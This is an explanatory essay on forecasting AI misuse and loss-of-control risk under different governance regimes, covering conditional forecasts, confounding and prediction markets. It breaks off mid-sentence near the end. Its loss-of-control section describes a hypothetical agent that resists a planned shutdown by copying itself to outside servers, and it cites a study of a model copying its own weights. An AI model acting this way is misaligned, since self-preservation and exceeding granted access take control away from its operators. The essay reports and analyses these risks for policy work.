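# Forecasting AI misuse and loss-of-control risk under different governance regimes

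## Risk forecasts and the policies they are meant to inform

An AI risk forecast is a probability that artificial intelligence will cause a stated harm within a stated period. Suppose a regulator is choosing among three policies for the most capable AI models: requiring developers to apply for a licence, setting a legal limit on the computation used to train a model, or letting developers publish their models for anyone to download. An adviser tells the regulator that there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe (an invented figure), but not what counts as a catastrophe or by when it would happen. Because the forecaster did not know which policy would be chosen, the figure is also an average across all three rather than the risk under any one of them.

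Public debate often uses P(doom), a nickname for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Lorica (2026) opens *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, a review of proposals for regulating the leading AI companies, by disclosing that his own P(doom) is on the low side. The disclosure is fair, and readers can allow for it, but he doesn't give the number, deadline or type of catastrophe that a regulator needs.

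### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is serious harm that people cause deliberately with the help of an AI system, such as when a gang gets a chatbot to write ransomware and then locks a hospital out of its records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with over 100 contributing experts, found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations.

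Loss of control is serious harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and that they cannot stop in time. Suppose a company gives an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, the job of keeping a service online. The agent treats a planned shutdown as an obstacle, copies itself to outside servers and disrupts other firms' networks while engineers are still looking for the copies. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights. They judged that AI systems could not yet operate on their own long enough to cause a severe loss of control, but their evidence stops before December 2025 and so does not cover 2026 models.

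Misuse requires a person with a motive, so a forecaster asks how many people want to do the harm, what currently stops them, and how much of that obstacle an AI system removes. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for loss of control: the system can undermine human control, it has a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and its operators have deployed it with enough access to do damage. A well-meaning company can create all three conditions, so loss of control does not require anyone who wants to do harm. The propensity can arise from ordinary training. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

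Because misuse and loss of control have different causes, one policy can push the two risks in different directions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates several possible futures on both. It rates a centrally controlled US government project to build advanced AI low for misuse, because few outsiders would get hold of the models, and high for loss of control, because the race to build them would continue. It rates a light-touch future, close to present practice, high on both. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers at an institute that favours a global halt to frontier AI development, and they are not based on data. Even so, they show a difference between the two risks that a combined number would hide.

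There is no settled definition of loss of control, which affects any attempt to count cases. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries, and proposed degrees from mere deviation to a strict loss of control that is both severe and hard to reverse. Bengio and colleagues count only scenarios in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), has a broader definition, in which people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A rogue agent that engineers stop after two days of serious damage would meet the EU definition but probably not Bengio and colleagues' definition.

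Misuse can overlap with loss of control, as when someone deliberately instructs a system to escape human oversight and do harm. That case belongs under misuse because the operator intended it, and a forecaster who also enters it under loss of control counts it twice. Barnett and Scher define misuse differently, including harm that incautious people cause by accident.

### Licensing, compute caps and open release

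A governance regime is the set of rules on developing and releasing AI in force over a stated period, together with how far they are enforced and obeyed. Rules can apply when developers train a model, when they release it in some form, or once users have access to it. Training means running a learning algorithm over large amounts of data to set the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output.

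Under licensing, a developer needs official permission before training or releasing certain models, usually those above some threshold of capability or risk. A typical proposal, a 2023 framework from Sen. Blumenthal's office, would require companies building sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body. Their licences would depend on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting.

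How much a licensing regime reduces risk depends heavily on when it requires a permit. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime with approval before release. The Ban Superintelligence Act would apply earlier. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), laboratories would need a permit to work on "advanced" AI at all, and a new department could update that definition as the technology changed. A permit required only for release leaves a company free to train a dangerous model and use it internally. It does something to limit misuse by outsiders, but little to prevent the company from losing control of an agent it runs itself.

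A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). It applies to whoever trains the model. Officials do not have to decide whether a given model is dangerous, which makes the cap simpler to apply but also cruder, since it can prohibit a harmless large model while allowing a dangerous small one. The cap alone does not restrict release, so a developer who complies with it can still publish the model.

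Open release means publishing a model's weights so that anyone can run and alter it. Under this regime, the law lets developers publish weights, and people who download them are bound only by general law. The usual alternative is for the developer to keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it watch for abuse and cut off customers. Bengio and colleagues credit open-weight models with large research and commercial benefits, particularly for people with fewer resources. They add that developers cannot recall the weights, that users can remove safeguards more easily, and that misuse becomes harder to trace. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting spread of risk as international and irreversible. By contrast, a government can later lift a cap or loosen a licence.

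Real regimes mix these. The draft SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would give the US Commerce Secretary power to block a release, which is close to licensing. It would also let a federal AI body limit the growth of capabilities or the "inputs" to developing frontier models, and computation is an obvious input. The FRONTIER Act takes an unusual approach to licensing, in which a Commerce Department official licenses the outside organisations that verify developers' work, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. None of these bills was law in early December 2026.

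Government oversight of AI can also be stricter in practice than the law requires. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI first launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the US government's request and released it broadly only after the administration approved it. No licensing act required this, so a forecaster who looked only at statutes would have assigned the United States to the wrong governance regime.

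### Probabilities, annual rates and time horizons

A probability of harm means little without the period it covers. A 5% chance over one year implies a much higher annual risk than a 5% chance over the rest of the century. Forecasts over different periods are easier to compare as annual rates, meaning the expected number of harmful events per year. A small rate nearly equals the probability of at least one event in a year. This approximation fails for large rates, such as two events a year, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

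Getting from a rate to a probability takes one formula. Write λ for the annual rate and T for the number of years, and cut the period into n short slices. Each slice has a chance of about λT/n of containing an event. The chance that every slice passes without one is (1 − λT/n) multiplied by itself n times, and as the slices shrink this approaches exp(−λT). The chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

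P(at least one event in T years) = 1 − exp(−λT)

At an annual rate of 1%, a figure invented for illustration, λT over ten years is 0.1, exp(−0.1) is about 0.905, and the probability of at least one event is about 9.5%. Adding up ten years of 1% gives 10%, which is the expected number of events, 0.1, written as a percentage. This is slightly higher than the probability because some futures contain two or more events, and the probability counts each of those futures only once.

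Solving the formula for the annual rate gives λ = −ln(1 − P)/T. The adviser's invented 5% implies a rate of about 0.51% a year if it covers ten years, but about 0.07% a year if it covers the 74 years from 2026 to 2100.

This calculation assumes that one event does not make another more or less likely and that the rate stays constant. A constant rate is hard to believe for a technology that changes every few months, but this is easily fixed by replacing λT with the sum of the rate over the period. Suppose the rate climbs steadily from zero to 2% a year over ten years instead of staying at 1% (both paths are invented for illustration). The ten-year probability is still 9.5%, but three quarters of the expected events now fall in the last five years.

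The same ten-year forecast can make a delay in starting a rule look dangerous or fairly safe, depending on how the risk is spread over the decade. Hashim and colleagues complain that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. The chance of a catastrophe during such a wait is about 1.5% on the constant path and about 0.2% on the rising path.

### Why there is so little to count

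For common harms, a forecaster would begin with the base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a class of past cases. Insurers price coverage for house fires this way. For catastrophic AI harm, there are almost no past cases to count. Rep. Trahan's office's *The Frontier Act* (2026) defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note on a draft with similar thresholds, found no damage over $1 billion and no widespread deaths in the incidents that leading laboratories had recently disclosed.

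A record of zero events does not imply a rate of zero. Laplace's rule, the classic way to handle this, estimates the chance of an event in the next trial as (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s events in n trials. The estimate depends on which trials are counted. If they are the years since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, which gave the field of AI its name, 70 years without an event give 1/72, or about 1.4% for the coming year. If they are only the four years since ChatGPT appeared, the estimate is 1/6, or about 17%. Both calculations are illustrations and neither deserves much trust, but they differ by a factor of twelve solely because they use different start dates.

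We can learn little about the risk of an AI catastrophe from earlier years, because the systems of the time could not have caused one. The record of smaller harms is also patchy. Bengio and colleagues report that, for most risks, there is still limited systematic data on how common and how severe AI-related harms are.

Experiments provide only limited evidence about loss-of-control risk. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence, a phrase they use to grade the evidence, not to give a probability. No study scored high on whether its findings carry over to real deployment. That may never change for the most dangerous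 properties, because a fully realistic test would require releasing a dangerous system. They also warn that the most severe incidents might escape detection after deployment, in which case even a careful count would be too low.

### Two ways to get a number

With so few cases, forecasters fall back on two kinds of method. One is to ask people for probabilities. This forces them to be specific, which experts often avoid. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasting for decades, said at a 2026 panel that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80% (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). Over ten years, that range corresponds to annual rates from about 2% to about 16%.

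Tetlock's tournaments identified superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate prediction. The forum post *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* expresses doubt that their skill carries over to the AI questions that matter most for policy. This doubt seems reasonable, because forecasters build their records on questions that resolve, and a catastrophe forecast for 2050 will not resolve for a long time.

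The other family builds the rate from its parts. For misuse, a forecaster might multiply the number of serious attempts a year by the chance that each succeeds. Two attempts a year, each with a 0.5% chance of success, give a rate of 0.01, or 1% a year. For loss of control, the forecaster might multiply the number of AI systems in sensitive positions by the yearly chance that each acts against its operators in a way that could cause serious harm, and by the chance that the operators fail to stop it in time. With 200 systems, a 0.1% chance that each acts this way and a 5% chance that the operators fail to stop it, the rate is again 1% a year. These inputs are all invented.

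The two rates match, but a regulator would reduce them in different ways. Screening customers might mean fewer misuse attempts but would not lower the risk from the 200 systems, where faster detection and shutdown would help. Building a forecast from separate factors lets the forecaster trace a policy to the factor it changes, and some factors have data even when the catastrophe itself has none. But the forecast can miss a route to harm that nobody thought to include. Someone also still has to estimate the 0.5%, which in practice often means asking the experts again.

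## Why a single risk forecast cannot compare policies

The adviser's 5% was an unconditional forecast, meaning one that averages over every policy the forecaster thinks possible. Any P(doom) figure stated without a policy is also unconditional. A regulator cannot use such a forecast to choose between policies, as a short piece of algebra shows.

### The averaging formula

Write H for the harm and R for a governance regime, and define the possible regimes so that exactly one of them will be in force. If the harm happens, it happens under one of these regimes, so P(H) is the sum, over all the regimes, of the probability that R is in force and the harm happens. Each of those probabilities equals the chance of the regime, P(R), multiplied by the chance of harm in the futures where governments adopt it, P(H | R). This last quantity is the conditional forecast. Adding up the regimes gives

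P(H) = Σ P(R) P(H | R)

Suppose the probability of harm is 1% with licensing and 5% without it, and the forecaster gives licensing a 50% chance. (These figures, and those in the variations below, are invented.) The unconditional forecast is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5% = 3%, which is neither the risk with licensing nor the risk without it.

Now suppose a licensing bill passes a difficult committee vote, and the forecaster raises the chance of licensing to 80%. The forecast falls by 40%, to 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%, even though the risk under each regime is unchanged. Someone who sees only the overall forecast might wrongly attribute the drop to a breakthrough in AI safety research.

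Readers also cannot work out the risk under each policy from the average alone. If licensing has a 50% chance of passing, a forecast of 3% could mean a risk of 1% with licensing and 5% without, 3% either way, or 5% with licensing and 1% without. Someone might believe the last if they expected licensing to push developers into countries with weaker oversight. Three people could therefore all forecast 3% but disagree about whether the bill would lower the risk, raise it or leave it unchanged. Two others could agree on the risk under each regime but forecast 3% and 1.8% because they disagree about how likely Congress is to pass the bill.

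The formula does set an upper limit on the risk under each regime. No term in the sum can be larger than the total, so P(H | R) is at most P(H)/P(R). If the forecast is 3% and licensing has a 50% chance, the risk under licensing is at most 6%. But if the forecaster gives a strict compute cap only a 2% chance, the upper limit is 150%, which rules out nothing. An unconditional forecast is therefore least informative about policies that forecasters consider unlikely, though regulators may need advice most when weighing unusual proposals.

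### Low forecasts that already assume regulation

Suppose an opponent of the licensing bill cites the 1.8% forecast and argues that such a small risk doesn't justify a new law. Legislators agree and drop the bill. The risk is now 5%, nearly three times the figure they relied on. The forecast was low only because the forecaster expected the bill to pass, so it could not show that the bill was unnecessary.

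A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, an essay about how far experts disagree, calls this inference invalid and suspects that some optimistic forecasts allow for governments banning or seriously curbing AI. Outsiders cannot tell what share of them do unless forecasters publish their P(R) along with their P(H).

Supporters of regulation can make a similar mistake by treating a high risk forecast as evidence that licensing would lower the risk. Someone who forecasts a 5% risk may think it is 5% with or without licensing. A high risk is still a good reason to look for a policy that lowers it.

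### Forecasts that change the policy they predict

Legislators may also read the forecast and act on it. Suppose the risk is still 1% with licensing and 5% without, and the chance of licensing rises linearly with the published forecast, from zero at a forecast of 0% to 100% at a forecast of 5%. This rule is also invented. A forecaster publishes 3%, which makes licensing 60% likely and brings the risk to 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%. The forecaster then corrects the figure to 2.6%. Some legislators become less worried, the chance of licensing falls to 52%, and the risk rises to 2.92%.

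Each correction is smaller than the last. If f is the published forecast in percent, the resulting risk is 5 − 0.8f. The forecast is still right after legislators have read it only if f equals that risk, which happens when f is about 2.8.

Sometimes no such number exists. Suppose instead that legislators adopt licensing if the forecast is 3% or more and otherwise do nothing. A forecast of 3% or more then leads to licensing, which lowers the risk to 1%, while a lower forecast leaves the risk at 5%, so any published forecast will be wrong. The two conditional forecasts, 1% with licensing and 5% without it, remain correct however legislators vote, provided that publishing them affects only the vote. If developers also read them and become more careful, the conditional risks will change too.

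There is some evidence from monetary policy that published forecasts can have this kind of influence. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) cites research suggesting that the interest-rate paths central banks announce may affect their later decisions, which would make those forecasts more likely to come true. An AI risk forecast that alarms a legislature into action could become less likely to come true, and its author may later seem to have raised a false alarm.

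### What an expert panel forecast in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in successive waves. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

The panel estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that would kill over 10% of humanity within a five-year period, under different scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2050 if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. For a catastrophe by 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%.

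"Slow" may be a misleading name for the scenario. A 2025 forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objects that the panel's slowest scenario already has AI at or near human-level general intelligence by the end of 2030. If so, the 1% does not apply to a world in which AI stalls.

The experts also gave forecasts without a scenario, which were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The averaging formula works for scenarios as well as for policies, and it gives 2% for 2050 if rapid progress has a 25% chance and slow progress 75%. The 2030 figures imply almost the same split, with rapid progress at 24%. This calculation is rough because LEAP also describes a moderate scenario, and because the medians of separate answers need not average the way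 one person's probabilities do.

It would be better to take the weights from the panel itself, but its question about the scenarios asks what share of panellists will pick each one in 2030 as the best match for reality, not how likely each scenario is. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that respondents probably misread the question and recommends asking for the probability directly.

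The larger problem for a regulator is that the panel's scenarios specify how fast AI improves and leave the policy open. Write C for rapid progress. The 5% is then another average over regimes:

P(H | C) = Σ P(R | C) P(H | R and C)

The weights can also differ between scenarios. If governments are more likely to regulate when AI advances quickly, the forecast for rapid progress gives more weight to regulation than the forecast for slow progress. The gap between 1% and 5% would then understate how much rapid progress would add to the risk if the rules stayed the same.

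Some panellists seem to have reasoned this way. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold, with some expecting warning events to prompt protective rules before then. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would drive at least one event that could serve as a warning, defined as one that kills 50 or more people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%. It is reasonable to lower a catastrophe forecast because governments will probably react, but an official who cited the lower figure as a reason not to react would be making the circular argument.

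The panel did forecast one policy, a restriction by the US, the UK or the EU on the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2030. Those who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and the EU AI Act powers that took effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later one thought companies' voluntary restraint would substitute for government action.

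The question was narrow. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but the institute did not count this because the models had already been released. Even a broader question would have supplied only P(R). To compare policies, the panel would have needed to estimate the risk of catastrophe both with and without such restrictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes the institute's newer dashboard of forecasts by AI models, which also includes forecasts conditional on different rates of AI progress.

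Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland came closer to varying the policy. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that they asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk under "business as usual", with no additional intervention, and under "pragmatic mitigations", meaning reasonable and cost-effective measures. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. With mitigations, five remained above 10%. The estimates cover the next five years, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

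"Pragmatic mitigations" is too vague to count as a governance regime, even though the benefit looks large. One expert may have pictured a licensing law and another better testing inside companies. The number of risks above 10% is also a poor measure of how far they fell, because a drop from 11% to 9% lowers the count as much as a drop from 40% to 1%.

### The Lucas critique

Forecasters who distrust expert opinion may prefer to extrapolate from data. This runs into a problem that the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, described in 1976. Economists were then using large statistical models to advise governments on policy. Lucas wrote the general form of these models as

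yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here yₜ is the state of the economy in period t, xₜ covers outside influences, including those the government controls, and εₜ is a random shock. θ is a set of numbers that economists estimated from past data. To compare two policies, they put each policy's values of x into F and compared the results.

This method works only if θ stays the same when the policy changes, and Lucas argued that there was no reason to expect that. θ summarises the decisions of households and firms, which depend partly on what they expect to happen. If a government adopts a new policy, their expectations will eventually change, and so will their decisions and θ.

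One of his cases is household spending. In Milton Friedman's theory, people spend a fixed fraction k of their permanent income, roughly what they expect to earn over the long run, and temporary gains and losses make little difference. An economist who can see only total income will therefore measure the response of spending to income as

k × Var(permanent) / [Var(permanent) + Var(temporary)]

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much each part of income varies. Take k = 0.9 and let half the variance be temporary (invented figures). The data will show people spending 45 cents of each extra dollar. That number will forecast spending quite well for as long as incomes keep varying in the same way. But if the government raises everyone's income permanently, people who understand that the rise is permanent will spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, twice what the model predicts.

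Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast well over short periods. He attributed this partly to forecasters revising their equations whenever recent predictions were wrong, which let them follow slow changes in θ. He argued that this short-term accuracy is no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy.

The critique shows that a past pattern can break when policy changes, but not that it always will or by how much. Keynesian economists later tested whether changes of policy regime had caused the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s, and mostly sought other explanations. For AI, the size of the change is also an empirical question, but a large change seems plausible because developers have a lot of money at stake in how they respond to a new rule, and criminals can switch to whichever model is easiest to misuse.

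### Extrapolating from incident counts

Counts of AI incidents are natural to extrapolate. One team at a forecasting hackathon used the AI Incident Database, a public record of events in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, to predict the number of incidents per year up to 2030.

The team fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts of separate events, in which the expected count grows by a constant factor each year. Because recorded incidents rose sharply from about 2021, the team let the growth rate change at that point. A simple model of this type is

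ln μₜ = a + bt + c × max(0, t − 2021)

where μₜ is the expected number of incidents in year t and a, b and c come from the data. The team used a separate model to divide the total among types of risk, such as malicious misuse and system safety failures. It then ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions to get a range of outcomes.

The forecast was 6 to 11 times as many recorded incidents a year by 2030, which means growth of roughly 43% to 62% a year over five years. The team also tested the method by using data from earlier years to predict the counts for 2022 to 2024. The model did not always beat a simple extension of the recent average, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged.

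This forecast is useful for an agency deciding how many investigators to hire if the rules stay much as they are. It can't help the agency choose between licensing and open release, because nothing in the equation represents policy, so the model gives the same forecast for both. The team says it did not account for future policy changes and that estimating policy effects from the database alone would be difficult.

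Adding a variable for licensing would not fix this if the database contains few or no years of licensing to learn from. The growth rate after 2021 reflects how developers released their models, how people used them, and what journalists and volunteers chose to record under the rules of those years. A licensing law could change all three. As an invented example, suppose the law requires developers to report incidents, and this doubles the share of incidents that are recorded. If the true number of incidents fell by 30%, the recorded number would still rise by 40% (2 × 0.7 = 1.4), and the law would appear to have increased harm when it had reduced it.

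Base rates carry over to a new policy only when the policy leaves the underlying process alone and people keep counting the events the same way. For example, the time hospitals need to recover from a ransomware attack depends mostly on their backups and staff. A licensing law for AI developers would probably not change it much, so the past average is a reasonable guess for the future. The past number of attacks is a less reliable guide, because the law might affect which tools attackers can get.

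Past counts are also more useful when the new policy closely resembles an old one, or when another country has already tried it. Even then, technology can change the rate while the policy stays the same. Lucas made a similar point about economics, noting that some changes in θ come from new technology rather than from people adapting to policy.

### How central banks state their assumptions

Central banks face the same problem when they forecast inflation, because it depends on interest rates they will set themselves. Coroneo describes several ways of handling this. A bank can assume that its rate will stay where it is, but this is least realistic in a crisis, when good forecasts matter most. It can use the path that financial markets expect, but markets are often wrong. In 2010 and 2011, for example, they expected the Bank of England to tighten policy, and it didn't. The bank can also publish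 its own expected path, but people may take it as a promise.

The Bank of England states that it uses the market path. In its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November, the central projection for inflation is 4.0% at the end of 2027. The same table gives the assumed interest rate, which rises from 3.9% at the end of 2026 to 4.9% a year later. The Bank then keeps that interest-rate path and changes the state of the economy. Projected inflation at the end of 2027 is 5.5% if energy prices stay higher and feed more strongly into wages and other prices, and 3.6% if demand is weaker.

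So far, this resembles the expert panel's slow and rapid scenarios, except that the policy is explicit and the same in each. Unlike the panel, the Bank also recalculates the outcome of each economic scenario under different interest-rate policies. One policy sets the rate using a formula based on spare capacity in the economy and inflation excluding energy. Under that formula, inflation in the central projection does not return to the 2% target within the forecast period.

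A panel on AI risk could copy this design by asking for the risk under rapid progress with licensing, then under rapid progress with open release, and so on for each combination of pace and policy. If that is too many questions, forecasters could at least state which policy they assumed.

Coroneo concludes that a central bank that wants accurate forecasts should assume the policy it is most likely to follow. A regulator comparing policies also needs forecasts for unlikely policies, and these are harder to check because most of those policies will never come into force. The Bank can set the width of its uncertainty bands from its own forecast errors since 2004, but AI catastrophe forecasters have no such record. Even with decades of data, the Bank struggles to estimate the effect of its own policy because it often raises interest rates when inflation is already rising.

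## The difference between observing a policy and imposing it

Central banks often raise interest rates when inflation is already rising, so someone who only compared periods of high and low rates might conclude that high rates cause inflation. Conditional forecasts of AI risk can mislead in the same way. If governments tend to regulate when AI looks dangerous, the futures with regulation will include many of the most dangerous ones, and regulation will look worse than it is.

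The conditional forecast P(H | R) is the probability of harm in only those futures where governments adopt regime R. The interventional forecast P(H | do(R)) is the probability of harm if someone imposed R regardless of the circumstances. The "do" comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect. A regulator deciding whether to impose R needs the interventional forecast, which can differ greatly from the conditional one.

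### A policy that halves the risk but looks harmful

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a warning state, in which AI systems show clear signs of danger. Governments regulate with probability 80% in the warning state and 10% otherwise. In the warning state, the probability of harm is 10% with regulation and 20% without it. Otherwise, it is 1% with regulation and 2% without. Regulation halves the risk in both states, but the conditional forecast of harm is 7% with regulation and about 3% without, because governments are much more likely to regulate in the warning state.

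It helps to picture 10,000 possible futures, divided in these proportions.

| | Regulated futures | Of these, with harm | Unregulated futures | Of these, with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning state | 1,600 | 160 | 400 | 80 |
| No warning | 800 | 8 | 7,200 | 144 |
| Total | 2,400 | 168 | 7,600 | 224 |

Harm occurs in 168 of the 2,400 regulated futures (7.0%) and 224 of the 7,600 unregulated ones (2.9%). Someone comparing these two conditional forecasts could conclude that regulation more than doubles the risk.

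Both forecasts are correct, but they describe different mixtures of futures. Two thirds of the regulated futures are in the warning state, compared with about 5% of the unregulated ones. To find the effect of regulation, we apply each policy to the same 10,000 futures. If governments regulated in all of them, harm would occur in 10% of the 2,000 warning futures and 1% of the other 8,000, for a total of 280 futures, or 2.8%. If governments never regulated, harm would occur in 560 futures, or 5.6%.

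Write w for the state of the world, which here is either "warning" or "no warning". The two kinds of forecast are then

P(H | R) = Σ P(w | R) P(H | R, w)

P(H | do(R)) = Σ P(w) P(H | R, w)

The conditional and interventional forecasts differ only in how they weight each state. The conditional forecast uses how common the state is among the regulated futures, while the interventional forecast uses how common it is among all futures.

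Pearl represents problems like this with arrows. Here, arrows run from the warning to regulation, from the warning to harm, and from regulation to harm. Imposing regulation deletes the first arrow, because the warning no longer affects whether governments regulate, and leaves the other two in place. Statisticians call a common cause such as the warning a confounder. The second formula gives the right answer only if w covers every confounder, and forecasters can rarely be sure that it does.

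The size of the error depends on how strongly governments react to warnings. If they regulated in only 30% of warning futures, both conditional forecasts would be about 4.9%, and regulation would appear to have no effect. If they regulated equally often with and without a warning, each conditional forecast would equal the corresponding interventional forecast.

The error can also make a policy look more effective than it is. A government that passes a licensing law may be more careful about AI in general and also fund safety research, in which case forecasters can mistake the effects of the research for effects of licensing. Harm can also cause the policy. A 2023 workshop found that a catastrophe makes compute limits more likely. If a catastrophe in 2027 leads to a compute cap in 2028, forecasters answering a carelessly worded question about the whole decade will count that future as one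 in which a cap and a catastrophe went together.

### Prediction markets with refunds

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if a stated event happens. Ignoring fees and interest, a price of 7 cents suggests that traders collectively think the event is about 7% likely. In a conditional prediction market, traders might bet on whether there will be an AI catastrophe if Congress passes a licensing law, and they get their money back if Congress doesn't pass it. Another market covers the case where the law fails.

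These prices inherit the problem. Someone who buys the licensing contract at price p expects to gain

P(R) × [P(H | R) − p]

because a refund means no gain or loss in the other futures. Buying is profitable when p is below P(H | R) and selling is profitable when p is above it, so trading pushes the price towards the conditional forecast. In the warning-state example, the prices would settle at 7.0 cents with regulation and 2.9 cents without. A trader might know that regulation halves the risk and therefore offer to sell the regulation contract at 2.8 cents. That trader would lose an average of 4.2 cents on every sale that Congress's decision left standing.

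The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to advise decision-makers. He later coined the name futarchy for a form of government in which voters choose the goals and betting markets choose the policies. His 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, compare the price of a bet on war if the US moves troops with the price if it doesn't, and they already list this potential problem under the name "decision selection bias".

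In 2015 Anders, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, gave an example in which the decision has no effect. American voters want to know whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would make a North Korean nuclear attack more likely. There are seven equally likely states of the world. In four of them Kim Jong-un stays in power, and each candidate wins two of these, one with an attack and one without. In the other three, rebels overthrow Kim and there is no attack. Clinton wins one of these and Bush wins two.

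The winner makes no difference in any of the seven possible states, so the probability of an attack is 2/7 whichever candidate the voters impose. But an attack follows in one of the three states where Clinton wins and one of the four where Bush wins, so the conditional probabilities are 1/3 and 1/4. Voters who followed the market would elect Bush, even though electing him would not reduce the risk. Everyone in the example knows all the probabilities, so neither secret information nor poor trading explains the mistake.

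The example is contrived, as several readers complained. The blogger Dynomight describes a more natural one in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. In a real 2022 market, people bet internet points, not money, on whether someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year. The prices implied an 18% chance if NATO declared a no-fly zone over any part of Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. A no-fly zone could cause a nuclear launch by bringing NATO and Russian planes into combat, which Dynomight thought was probably the right explanation. But declaring one could also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than outsiders had realised and likely to take other risks. We can't tell from the prices how much of the difference each explanation accounts for.

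A licensing law could be a similar signal. If a government passes one after seeing confidential test results, the law is evidence that the results were bad, so traders who haven't seen them will raise their estimate of the risk under licensing.

The distinction is still easy to miss. In July 2026, Marginal Revolution's *From prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* described cleaner estimates of conditional probabilities as "exactly what a decision maker needs".

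### Letting the market decide

In 2025, the same blogger used a puzzle about two coins to challenge the proposal to commit in advance to whichever policy the market favours. Under that commitment, only the price can influence the decision, which seems to leave no room for a hidden common cause. Hanson discusses the puzzle at length in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*.

Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. When the market closes, the operator flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, so it should have the higher price.

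But suppose traders expect someone to reveal the truth about coin B before the market closes. If B is always heads, its price will rise, the operator will flip it and everyone holding a contract will win. If B is always tails, its price will collapse and the contract holders will get their money back. A trader who pays 90 cents for a contract on coin B can therefore gain 10 cents without risking a loss.

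The revelation does not have to be certain. Let q be the chance that it comes in time, and suppose that otherwise the operator flips B because its price is higher. A trader breaks even at the price p for which

0.59q(1 − p) + (1 − q)(0.59 − p) = 0

and so p = 0.59/(1 − 0.41q). Coin B overtakes coin A's 60 cents once q is above about 4%.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, actually ran this market, with the truth about coin B due to come out a day before the close. According to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders bid coin B up to about 90%. The price was right by the close, after the truth had come out, but anyone who had acted on the earlier price would have picked the wrong coin.

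The blogger also offered a theorem that no payout rule can fix this. Let x be the price a trader pays, y the closing price and z the outcome, such as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The payout f(x, y, z) can be anything, except that traders get x back if y is below some threshold c. A trader's expected payout is then

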